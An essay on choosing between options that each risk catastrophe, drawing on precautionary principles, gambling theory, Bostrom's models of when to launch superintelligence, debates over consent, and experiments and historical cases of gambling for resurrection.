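The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The dangers are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions well, because the buyer gives up a modest sum to avoid losing everything. But Gardiner's rule requires an acceptable guaranteed minimum, so it doesn't apply when both options can end in ruin. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves the chooser without guidance in those cases.

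The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a much broader "strong" precautionary principle, which requires regulating anything that might harm people or the environment, however weak the evidence and however expensive the rules. Sunstein objects that regulation creates risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Defenders reply that sensible versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. In the test case both dangers are severe, so only the second point helps, and it requires comparing the two risks.

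Sunstein's own rule for catastrophes is narrower. Roughly, when regulators cannot tell how likely the possible disasters are, they should take special care to eliminate the worst one. This rule settles the choice if only one of two options could lead to the worst disaster, but if both could, it has the same problem as maximin.

Daniel Steel proposes a repair for such principles. His precautionary principle has three parts: a harm to avoid, a standard of evidence that the harm might happen, and a precaution to take when the evidence meets that standard. He adds two requirements. "Consistency" means that the same principle must not also recommend against the precaution. "Efficiency" means choosing the least burdensome precaution among those that pass this test. To apply the principle, the chooser specifies the harm and then finds the least demanding standard of evidence that meets the consistency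 requirement.

Suppose the standard is a probability, and the principle forbids any option whose risk of ruin reaches it. At 10%, or any other standard up to 60%, the principle forbids both options in the test case, so it is inconsistent. Just above 60%, it forbids declining and permits going ahead. Used this way, Steel's method always selects the option with the lowest risk of ruin. But Steel doesn't require numerical probabilities. If scientists could say only that both dangers were plausible, the method might not distinguish between the options.

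### The argument from repeated exposure

Taleb and colleagues would forbid any action that could cause ruin on a global scale, partly because small risks add up when they are repeated. If it is reasonable to take a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin once, it is reasonable to take it again. After 10,000 exposures the total risk is 63%, and after 50,000 it is 99.3%. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

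The argument works well against ceilings that apply to one action at a time. A million actions, each with a risk of three in a million, carry a total risk of about 95%. But a limit on the total risk solves this problem without forbidding everything. Someone who accepts a 1% total risk could take a one-in-10,000 risk about 100 times and then stop. Ruin also isn't inevitable if the risks shrink fast enough. If the first is one in 10,000 and each later risk is half the one before, the total never exceeds one in 5,000.

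When declining is also dangerous, the argument against risking ruin can favor going ahead. If a danger returns every year, refusing to act leaves us repeatedly exposed to it. A single gamble that removes the danger may be the only way to avoid eventual ruin, as in Binder's model of when to launch a superintelligent AI.

Taleb and colleagues' claim that ruin is infinitely bad does not settle the test case either. A 60% chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as an 80% chance of one, even though the first option is twice as likely to avoid the loss.

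Taleb and colleagues do consider cases in which the alternative seems dangerous. Supporters of genetically modified crops sometimes argue that people will starve without them. Taleb and colleagues compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that hunger comes from bad economic and agricultural policies, and that the corn America burns as ethanol could feed two thirds of a billion people. If they are right, supporters have overlooked a safer option, and this is not a case in which every option risks ruin.

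For threats that already exist, they advise removing the cause of the danger instead of adding a new intervention, which may have unforeseen effects. This is good advice when the cause is something people can stop doing. It is less useful against an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, where any defence would be an intervention.

### Minimising the chance of ruin

Most of these rules can be repaired by requiring the chooser to take the option with the lowest probability of ruin and to consider other benefits only to break ties. The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, with Steel, developed a theory of this kind. In their theory, no ordinary gain can make up for a catastrophe, but a 60% risk of one is still better than an 80% risk.

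The repaired rule allows no trade-offs between the risk of ruin and other benefits. Suppose one option has a 60% risk of ruin and a prize worth 1, and another has a 60.1% risk and a prize worth 100. The rule favours the first, though its risk is only 0.1 percentage points lower. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that anyone who accepts even one trade of a sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe for some other benefit must reject a rule that always forbids such trades. This holds even if some outcomes or probabilities cannot be compared.

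A softer rule might ignore small differences in risk, such as those below one percentage point, but these add up. If each of ten successive options offered a slightly better prize than the one before for an extra 0.9 points of risk, someone following the rule could accept every step and raise the risk from 60% to 69%.

Another problem arises when some catastrophes are worse than others. Suppose two options each have a 50% risk of catastrophe, but one is more likely to kill a million people and the other is more likely to kill everyone. Peterson considered a version of the rule that treats such options as equally good. Stewart proves that this version conflicts with the principle that making a worse outcome less likely is an improvement. Using expected value to break the tie avoids this particular conflict.

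Stewart also suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second. The chooser keeps every option that has the highest expected utility at some probability in the plausible range, then picks the one whose lowest expected utility across that range is highest. In the earlier example, both plans pass the first step if the plausible range for the chance that the problem is hard is 20% to 80%. At 80%, plan A has a 74% risk of ruin and plan B has about an 80% risk, so the chooser picks plan A.

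### When avoiding ruin requires a bold bet

A problem from the theory of gambling shows that large, bold steps can carry a lower risk of ruin than small, cautious ones.

A gambler has $25 and needs $100. Each bet pays even money and has a 40% chance of winning. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that in an unfavourable game like this, the best chance of reaching the target comes from "bold play", which means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Here the gambler stakes $25 and, if that bet wins, stakes the resulting $50. Both bets must win, so the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

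If the gambler bets one dollar at a time, the chance of turning x dollars into N is:

(1 − (q/p)^x) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

Here p is the chance of winning a bet and q is the chance of losing it. With x = 25, N = 100 and q/p = 1.5, the result is about six chances in 100 trillion.

Small bets do badly because they add up to a larger total stake, and the gambler loses a fifth of that total on average. A bold player stakes $25 and then, 40% of the time, another $50. The total stake averages $45, for an average loss of $9 and an average final sum of $16. Because the gambler ends with either $100 or nothing, the chance of success is 16%. Someone betting a dollar at a time makes about 125 bets on average, for an average loss of almost the whole $25.

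In a favourable game the ranking reverses, as Ekhad and Zeilberger (2014), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, explain. Small bets then give the advantage time to build up before a run of bad luck can bankrupt the gambler. These are the chances of turning $25 into $100:

| Strategy | 40% chance per bet | 50% chance per bet | 60% chance per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 16% | 25% | 36% |
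| $25 bets | 12% | 25% | 42% |
| $5 bets | 0.2% | 25% | 87% |
| $1 bets | almost zero | 25% | 99.996% |

A deadline can make larger bets necessary even in a favourable game. With time for only two bets, a gambler can turn $25 into $100 only through bold play. With more time, bets of intermediate size can work very well. Ekhad and Zeilberger consider a gambler who has $100, needs $200, and wins 60% of bets. Betting a dollar at a time makes success almost certain but takes about 500 rounds on average. Staking about a tenth of the money each time gives a 99.99% chance of success and takes about 45 rounds.

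Bold play isn't always best, even in an unfavourable game. Schweinsberg's *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* studies casinos that limit the size of a bet. Suppose the limit is $30, the target is $100, each bet has a 10% chance of winning, and the gambler has $49. Staking the full $30 and playing boldly afterwards succeeds about 1.24% of the time. Staking $29 first raises this to about 1.29%, because a gambler who loses the first bet then has $20 instead of $19, and can reach $100 with three wins in a row instead of four. Bold play can also fail to be best when the odds depend on how much money the gambler has.

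Biologists have proposed a similar rule for animals looking for food. Suppose a small bird needs 12 seeds to survive the night. One patch always provides 10, and another is equally likely to provide 5 or 15. The bird would certainly die if it chose the steady patch, so it should choose the variable one. If it needs only 8 seeds, it should choose the steady patch. In a 1980 experiment, Thomas Caraco and colleagues found that yellow-eyed juncos roughly followed this rule, switching between steady and variable food depending on how hungry they were. Later experiments with other species have given mixed results. Many animals avoid variable amounts of food even when they are short of energy, so the evidence that animals generally follow the rule is weaker than the mathematical case for it.

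### Avoiding ruin for ever

A gambler who reaches $100 can stop, but a company, or humanity, has to go on surviving. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (Guilmant, Luca and colleagues, 2026) studies an investor who repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of gambles and wants only to avoid running out of money. If no gamble on the list has a positive expected gain, and doing nothing isn't an option, ruin is certain whatever the investor does. Bold play can't help because there is no target at which to stop.

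When some gambles are favourable, the one with the highest average gain may still be the wrong choice. In one example, gamble A is equally likely to gain $10 or lose $1, while gamble B gains $1 three quarters of the time and loses $1 otherwise. A's average gain is $4.50 and B's is 50 cents. But an investor with only $1 has a 50% chance of immediate ruin with A, and only a one-in-three chance of ever being ruined if they always choose B.

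In this example, B is the better choice at every level of wealth. Always choosing B gives an investor with $10 a one-in-59,049 chance of eventual ruin. Choosing A once and then returning to B raises that to about one in 39,366. By choosing B instead, the investor gives up an average of $4 to avoid less than one extra chance of ruin in 100,000. Few people would want to be that careful with $10, and the same objection applies to any rule without trade-offs.

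The 2026 paper's main result is that the best strategy can be surprisingly complicated. In 2012 Antonín Kučera conjectured that the investor always has a best strategy whose choices eventually follow a repeating pattern as wealth increases. Guilmant and colleagues disprove this with two gambles, neither of which can gain more than $1 or lose more than $3 at a time. The best choices in their example seem to repeat every $341 at first, but the pattern breaks when wealth reaches $1,774, and the choices never settle into a repeating pattern.

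This matters less in practice than it might seem, because an investor with at least one favourable gamble can get as close as they like to the lowest possible risk of ruin by always choosing the gamble with the highest average gain once they are rich enough. Being careful when poor and seeking growth when rich is therefore nearly the best policy, even for someone who cares only about survival.

### When the case for boldness applies

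The argument for bold play depends on a fixed target, known odds and no worthwhile way to stop. Ladish's card player who is far behind meets these conditions fairly well, because the rules define winning, the player knows the deck, and conceding is no better than losing. Few people in real danger are in that position, although many act as if they were. Economists call it "gambling for resurrection" when managers of failing firms take long shots.

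Suppose the gambler needs $100 for an operation and will die without it. If the gambler's $25 is useless for anything else, bold play is right. But if $25 would buy a drug with a 20% chance of saving the gambler's life, the drug is better than a 16% chance of paying for the operation. Likewise, if $50 would buy a treatment that works half the time, the gambler should stop after winning the first bet, because staking the $50 has only a 40% chance of success.

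Uncertainty about the odds weakens the case for bold play even more. Suppose the gambler thinks the chance of winning each bet is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. One-dollar bets almost always fail if the game is unfavourable and almost always succeed if it is favourable, so they succeed 50% of the time on average, compared with 26% for bold play. Bold play is better only if the gambler is more than 80% sure that the game is unfavourable. Staking everything on the first bet also carries a good chance of going broke before learning the odds, while a gambler who starts with small bets can watch the results and switch to bold play if the odds turn out to be bad.

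## Whose losses count, and who may take the gamble

A gambler who bets $25 to try to pay for an operation risks nobody else's life, but someone who launches a technology that might cause human extinction risks the lives of everyone alive and the existence of everyone who might have been born later. How much risk is worth taking depends on which of those losses count and whether anyone may take such a gamble for other people.

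### The living and the unborn

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Few people in the distant future qualify, because a large decision changes who has children and when, and therefore who is born. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills about eight billion people, all of whom would have died eventually. An impersonal view also counts the value of later lives, which makes extinction far worse.

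In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the future. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed, although this argument seems to favor the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources were usable for one billion years, a year's delay would lose only a billionth of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years. For utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, he simplified the practical advice to "Minimize existential risk!"

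The argument holds only if future lives are worth living, at least part of their value adds up across lives, and that value is discounted very little. Bostrom says the argument still works with some discounting, but at a constant rate of 1% a year, a year's delay would reduce the future's value by about 1%, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify waiting only about a year.

Suppose developers could launch superintelligence now, or wait 100 years and launch it with no risk, and nothing else threatened humanity in the meantime. By Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, waiting would lose 100 billionths of the future's value, so the most risk worth taking now is one in ten million. In his 2026 model, people alive today could expect 1,400 more years of life if an immediate launch succeeded, but about 150 if they waited, because few of them would live to see the safe launch. By that measure, the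 most risk worth taking is 89%.

Bostrom had partly anticipated the second result. In *Astronomical Waste*, he wrote that person-affecting utilitarians should put more emphasis on speed if people alive today had even a small chance of living to enjoy the benefits. If living people had no real chance of benefiting, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a terrible loss but comparable in size to the losses from poverty and disease.

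The two views don't always conflict. If going ahead carries a 60% risk of extinction, declining carries an 80% risk, and the survivors' futures are equally good, both views favour going ahead. An impersonal view can also favour a gamble that ends a lasting danger, as in the timing model in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily taking risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole.

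### Adding a little concern for the future

The 2026 paper leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He suggested the view might be a "caucus" in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which someone unsure about ethics gives seats to each plausible theory.

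Several readers felt the paper didn't present its conclusions so modestly. It describes surgery as the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without adding "on a person-affecting view". Bostrom pointed out that the title mentions "existing people". One critic replied that existing people care about the future of humanity too, so readers can't tell from the title that the paper leaves this concern out.

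People who care even a little about future generations should wait much longer to launch than a calculation based only on their own lifespans implies. One reader tested this by recoding the model. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own lifespans should launch after eight months, and can expect 1,120 years of life. People willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations can wait 11 years and still expect 1,008 years. By the model's formula, waiting 11 years instead of eight months lowers the risk of extinction from about 19% to 6%.

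Whether people would make that sacrifice is less clear. Another participant in the discussion pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Birth rates are weak evidence, since someone can want humanity to continue without wanting to raise children.

A further objection is that the same reasoning would have justified gambles by earlier generations. Suppose an alchemist in the year 1300 had a potion with a 10% chance of giving everyone alive 1,400 years of life and a 90% chance of killing them all. Taking it would have given people an average of 140 years of life, several times what they could otherwise expect. A strict person-affecting view favours taking it, even though it would probably have prevented everyone born since 1300 from existing. Defenders of the view can reply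 that people who never exist are not harmed. Most of us are glad that nobody had the potion, but we are not neutral judges, because our own existence was at stake.

### A chance of killing everyone, or killing a fraction for certain

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom in his model can be read more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. One reader argued that this concession undermines the whole approach.

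One hypothetical launch of superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years of life. A second is certain to kill a random 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Either way, each person has a 3% chance of surviving and an average of 42 years of life. Under the simple model, the two launches are therefore equally good, and slightly better than the 40 years people would have without superintelligence, even though almost everyone would call the second launch an atrocity.

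The reader then added a little concern for later generations. The second launch leaves about 240 million survivors, who could rebuild, while the first will probably leave none. That makes the first launch worse than the second, and so apparently worse than an atrocity.

The problem remains in Bostrom's timing model. When safety improved by 5% a year, launching at the best time still carried a 32% risk. By the same equivalence, this is like killing about 2.5 billion people to give the others very long lives.

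Bostrom gave three replies. He said the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He also said there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are the same. Finally, he said random killing would leave extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians dislike even when everyone had the same chance of surviving.

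His first reply is fair, but it means nobody can use the 97% limit as a reason to launch. The second is plausible for someone who merely fails to stop a technology, but less convincing for the developer, who performs the launch. The third has the strange implication that a catastrophe is better in one respect if it leaves no survivors, because then nobody is better off than anyone else.

Consent is a better defence. If 1,000 patients have an operation with an 18% death rate, about 180 of them will die, as the surgeons know beforehand. We don't say that the surgeons killed 180 people to benefit 820, because each patient agreed to the risk for the sake of their own survival. Even the second launch would look different if everyone on Earth had volunteered for it. The equivalence objection therefore shows that average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch, but not that every gamble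 with many lives is like murder.

### Deaths that come together

The objection also raises the question of whether many deaths at once are worse than the same expected number spread out. Jones acknowledges that many people instinctively consider a chance of extinction worse than the same expected number of deaths without extinction. Allowing for this view could lower the risk worth accepting for economic growth.

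In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) review research on a closely related preference. They call someone catastrophe averse if, among options with the same expected number of deaths, that person prefers the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. A catastrophe-averse person would want the American president and vice president to fly on separate planes, which makes it more likely that at least one of them dies but much less likely that both do.

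The opposite preference can also be sensible. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four planes is defective. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that all survive. Each person's risk is 25% either way, but flying together spares the family from bereavement.

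Rheinberger and Treich's table lists 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. Thirteen show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, for instance, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

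The wording of a choice can reverse which option most people prefer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600. Under one, 400 people would certainly die, while the other had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. Given this description, 78% chose the gamble, but 72% chose the certain result when the experimenters described the same programmes by the number of lives saved.

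Some of these choices also reflect a dislike of unfairness more than an attitude to catastrophe. In one study, 52 of 53 people preferred to give 100 islanders equal doses of a scarce serum, which left each with a 10% risk of death. The alternative was to reduce the risk to 5% for half of them and leave the rest at 15%. Both options had an expected death toll of ten, but equal doses made very high and very low tolls slightly more likely.

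This research is weak evidence about extinction. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Extinction also differs from a large accident because no survivors remain to have children, so on an impersonal view, equal expected deaths do not mean equal total loss. Someone could think that 30 deaths in one crash are no worse than 30 in separate crashes and still agree with the instinct Jones describes.

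Official practice varies too. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life, so it ignores whether the deaths happen in one accident or many. Some European regulators instead limit how often accidents of each size may happen. A neutral limit allows accidents that kill 100 or more people a tenth as often as those that kill ten or more. A catastrophe-averse limit might allow them only a hundredth as often.

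### The patient can refuse

A surgeon's patient can hear the odds, weigh them against her own hopes and say no. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks permission to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström complains that AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

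He also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. Häggström won't name his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10%. A person's willingness to run a risk, whatever its size, doesn't give them permission to impose it on someone else.

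In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes the same complaint about Bostrom's 2026 paper. He accuses Bostrom of a "shockingly elitist mindset" for writing nothing about consent, and objects that the paper replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation of their wellbeing. He says ordinary people would probably find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of death in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000.

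That is a guess that isn't based on a survey. The thalassaemia patients in the earlier study accepted a risk of about 30% for a cure, but they were seriously ill and had chosen the transplant themselves, so their answer isn't a good guide to what healthy people would accept either.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected similarly in the online discussion that the analysis has a utilitarian planner decide on the patient's surgery. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the comparison with surgery can't justify a launch until somebody has asked the people it would put at risk, who are the patient in this comparison.

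People who think about ethics in terms of rights can make a more basic objection, that each person has a right not to be exposed to a serious risk of death without their consent, and that benefits to other people don't cancel this right. A right against any risk at all would forbid driving, which endangers pedestrians without their consent. A workable version has to allow small risks that people impose on each other for everyone's benefit, but that exception doesn't cover a large risk of killing everyone.

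Medical consent is also hard to extend to a whole population. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that people have not given informed consent if they cannot opt out. But if everyone could veto a project that affects everyone, almost no such project would go ahead. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

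Even a 60% majority would expose more than three billion people to a risk they had not voted for. Young children, who have the most years to lose, could not vote, and neither could future generations. Collective consent is therefore a weaker justification than a patient's signature, though it is much better than a decision by a few companies.

Supporters of going ahead can reply that declining imposes risks too. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day includes people who might gladly accept a dangerous launch as their only chance of survival, and who haven't consented to healthy people refusing it on their behalf.

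This shows that declining has victims, but not that the two cases are morally equal. The people who die during a delay die of disease, whereas a failed launch would kill people who were in no immediate danger. A dying patient can ask for a risky operation, but few people think she can demand a treatment with a 20% chance of killing the whole town.

The reply is stronger if declining endangers everyone. If going ahead would cut each person's risk of death from 80% to 60%, with the same prize, everyone has a reason to agree. Doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies on the assumption that they would consent. But that practice depends on the patient being unable to answer and the doctor having good evidence about the odds. Most of the world's population can answer, and people disagree sharply about the odds of surviving AI.

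### Who would want to hurry

Even people who care only about their own lives would not all choose the same launch date. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Giving Bostrom's formula different death rates for an older person, who has ten years left on average, and a younger one, who has 60, produces these life expectancies:

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Older person | Younger person |
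|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 48% | 700 years | 720 years |
| 4 years | 33% | 630 years | 880 years |
| 13 years | 13% | 350 years | 1,000 years |

The earliest date is best for the older person and the latest for the younger one. The real gap is probably wider, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has about the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. The young could therefore wait for years at little risk to themselves.

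Health and wealth divide people in the same way. Someone who is ill may not survive a delay, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom says that average remaining life expectancy is lower in poor countries than in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

These differences matter to prioritarians, who think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. In the example, if both people count equally, the best time to launch is after about four years. If only the person with the lower life expectancy counts, the best time is after four months, because the older person's life expectancy is still the lower of the two even then. Bostrom therefore thinks that priority for the worse off is a reason to launch sooner.

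That conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. The old have the stronger claim if it is the people with the fewest years left, but the young do if it is the people who have lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the only dose just for having lived less. He prefers to compare total lifespans. He suggests that this still favours hurrying in rich countries, because people now around 80 can expect shorter total lives than the young, who will benefit from decades of medical progress.

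Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This would favour a much later launch, because the young would lose the most if it failed and the old would gain little if it succeeded. He thinks supporters of this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it can't show how much anyone would value their 800th year.

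The argument for hurrying on behalf of the poor also assumes that they would share in the benefits, a question Bostrom mostly sets aside. Suppose a person with 40 years left would have only a one-in-100 chance of getting the life-extending treatment after a successful launch, and would otherwise live as long as before. A successful launch would then give them about 54 years on average instead of 1,400. The highest risk worth taking to launch immediately rather than never would fall from 97% to 25%.

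## How people misjudge desperate choices

People can justify almost any gamble if they are too pessimistic about the alternative, so it matters how well they judge such choices. Experiments and history both suggest that people who feel cornered sometimes take gambles they should refuse.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to imagine choosing between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. A typical Israeli family earned about 3,000 pounds a month. Although the gamble's average loss was larger, at 3,200 pounds, 92% chose it. When the sums were gains instead, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000.

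Gambling to avoid a loss is sometimes reasonable. Someone who would lose their home over a debt of 3,000 may be no worse off owing 4,000, so they may lose nothing by risking the larger debt for a chance to avoid both. The bird was in a similar position because it would have starved on the steady patch.

The answers to another pair of questions in the same study are harder to defend. One group imagined receiving 1,000 pounds, then chose between gaining another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining another 1,000. A second group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an equal chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84% of the first group took the certain option, while 69% of the second group gambled.

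Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explain that people usually judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a neutral point, such as the status quo, instead of asking how well off it would leave them. This is why people's answers to the earlier disease question depended on its wording.

These patterns have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. When they pooled the countries, 16 of the 17 results replicated, although most effects within individual countries were smaller than in 1979.

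### When both options can lose everything

Perfors and Van Dam found in *Human decision making in black swan situations* (2018) that many people don't compare the two dangers when both options are dangerous. They gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 30 to 70 cents, and asked them to choose between two options. The riskier one offered larger gains but carried a chance of roughly one in 1,000 of losing every point. The other option was completely safe for about half the participants. For the rest, it carried a one-in-10,000 chance of total loss, a fifteenth of the riskier option's.

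Based on the test statistics, about 56% of participants chose the safer option when it carried no risk. When both options could lose everything, about 69% chose the riskier one.

Neither choice lowered the expected payoff much, because the experiment's two options were almost equally good. In a second experiment, with 485 new participants, total loss was about ten times more likely, so the safer option had a much higher expected value. About 60% chose the safer option when it was completely safe, but about 57% chose the riskier one when both options could lose everything.

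Participants made similar choices whether they had 3,000 or 7,000 points to lose. Perfors and Van Dam conclude that people noticed whether an option carried a risk of total loss but paid little attention to how large the risk was. Losing 70 cents is not a catastrophe, so people might take more care over a real one. Participants also did a little better when they had to choose a policy for 2,000 plays. In the second experiment, they no longer preferred the riskier option when choosing this way, though they still didn't favour the safer one.

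Someone who learns that declining is dangerous could make the same mistake by treating the two dangers as equal and choosing the option with the better outcome if it succeeds. In the earlier choice between a 60% risk and an 80% risk, that would mean ignoring that the lower risk doubles the chance of survival from 20% to 40%.

People seem to do better when they can see the results of their choices as they go. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked 157 people to choose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe one paid a penny half the time. The risky one paid ten pence nearly half the time but had a 5% chance of "extinction", which ended all further earnings.

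For 67 of the participants, extinction also wiped out everything they had already earned. Under the best strategy, 67% of them would have survived to the end of the game, and 57% did, a difference that could be due to chance. The other 90 could keep their earnings, which made risks more worthwhile, especially near the end. Only 10% of them would have survived under the best strategy, but 23% did, so as a group they were too cautious.

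*Decision making under extinction risk* also found, in three experiments with this kind of task, that people's general strategies were fairly good. But they took risks to win back losses and gave too little weight to the future earnings they would lose by going extinct. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants could pay to reduce an extinction risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10% in each round. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and went extinct more often than they would have under the best strategy. Elga and colleagues found a similar tendency to divide money too evenly between dangers.

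Falling behind a competitor might also make people reckless, but the evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback. In the planned tests, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

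A later exploratory analysis of data from 338 players suggested that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. That result is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for each player's first move, so the title overstates the evidence. The tendency to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had done so was much more robust.

### Gambling for resurrection

Managers of failing firms who gamble for resurrection may not be misjudging anything, because other people will bear the losses. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million but has assets of only £90 million. If it closes now, its owners get nothing and the government's deposit insurer must pay £10 million. The owners could instead stake everything on a venture with a 20% chance of raising the assets to £110 million and an 80% chance of reducing them to £70 million. The results, in millions of pounds,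 are:

| | Owners | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Close now | 0 | −10 |
| Gamble and win (20%) | +10 | 0 |
| Gamble and lose (80%) | 0 | −30 |
| Gamble, on average | +2 | −24 |

Closing would leave the owners with nothing, so they gain on average from the gamble however unlikely it is to succeed. The insurer would want them to gamble only if the chance of success were above two thirds.

The same table fits a leader who is losing a war and will lose office if it ends now. The leader takes the place of the owners, and the country takes the place of the insurer. Downs and Rocke (1994) analysed this problem with a formal model in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. Citizens usually know less than their leader about whether a war is wise, so they have to judge the leader by the outcome. Removing leaders who lose wars discourages reckless ones from starting them, but it also gives a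 leader who is already losing a reason to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end.

In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans similarly argues that Germany's leaders kept fighting the First World War, and raised their demands as their prospects worsened, because they feared that even a modest defeat would bring upheaval at home. The argument fits the German case well, but historians can rarely prove that a leader prolonged a war to stay in power, since the leader may also have believed victory was possible.

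Evidence from larger numbers of leaders is mixed. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders were less likely to start an international crisis when they were in more danger of losing office. Their later book, *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), found that the danger of removal by force, such as a coup, made conflict more likely. A leader who expects prison or death has more reason to gamble than one who expects to lose an election and retire.

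Banks seem to gamble less often than the table suggests. The usual example of such gambling is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open and some put insured deposits into speculative property. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) quotes other economists who call this behavior typical of banks in trouble.

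*How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020) tested this view using data on American banks from 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. It counted a bank as distressed if it was among the worst tenth on two measures, its capital and its estimated distance from default. Over the following year, these banks became safer on average. Outside a crisis, their capital rose by about 0.8 percentage points as a share of their assets. They closed branches, cut dividends and raised new money, and their bad loans declined. Even banks that later failed were shrinking in the months before failing.

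This is good evidence that most distressed banks don't gamble. But Ben-David and colleagues note that some may, and that banks might have become even safer without the incentive to gamble. They credit regulation, outside monitoring and managers' own interests with limiting that incentive's effect. Those safeguards are much weaker for a national leader in wartime, or for anyone else whose decisions outsiders can't inspect.

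When a leader says that stopping would mean ruin, it therefore matters whose ruin that is. The bank's owners can truthfully say they have nothing to lose, but the insurer could lose another £20 million.

### The case for preventive war

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, some influential people argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before the Soviets had a large nuclear arsenal. They thought a later war was very likely and would be far worse. Political scientists call the serious strategic basis for this argument the commitment problem. A rising country may sincerely promise to behave well while it is weak, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong.

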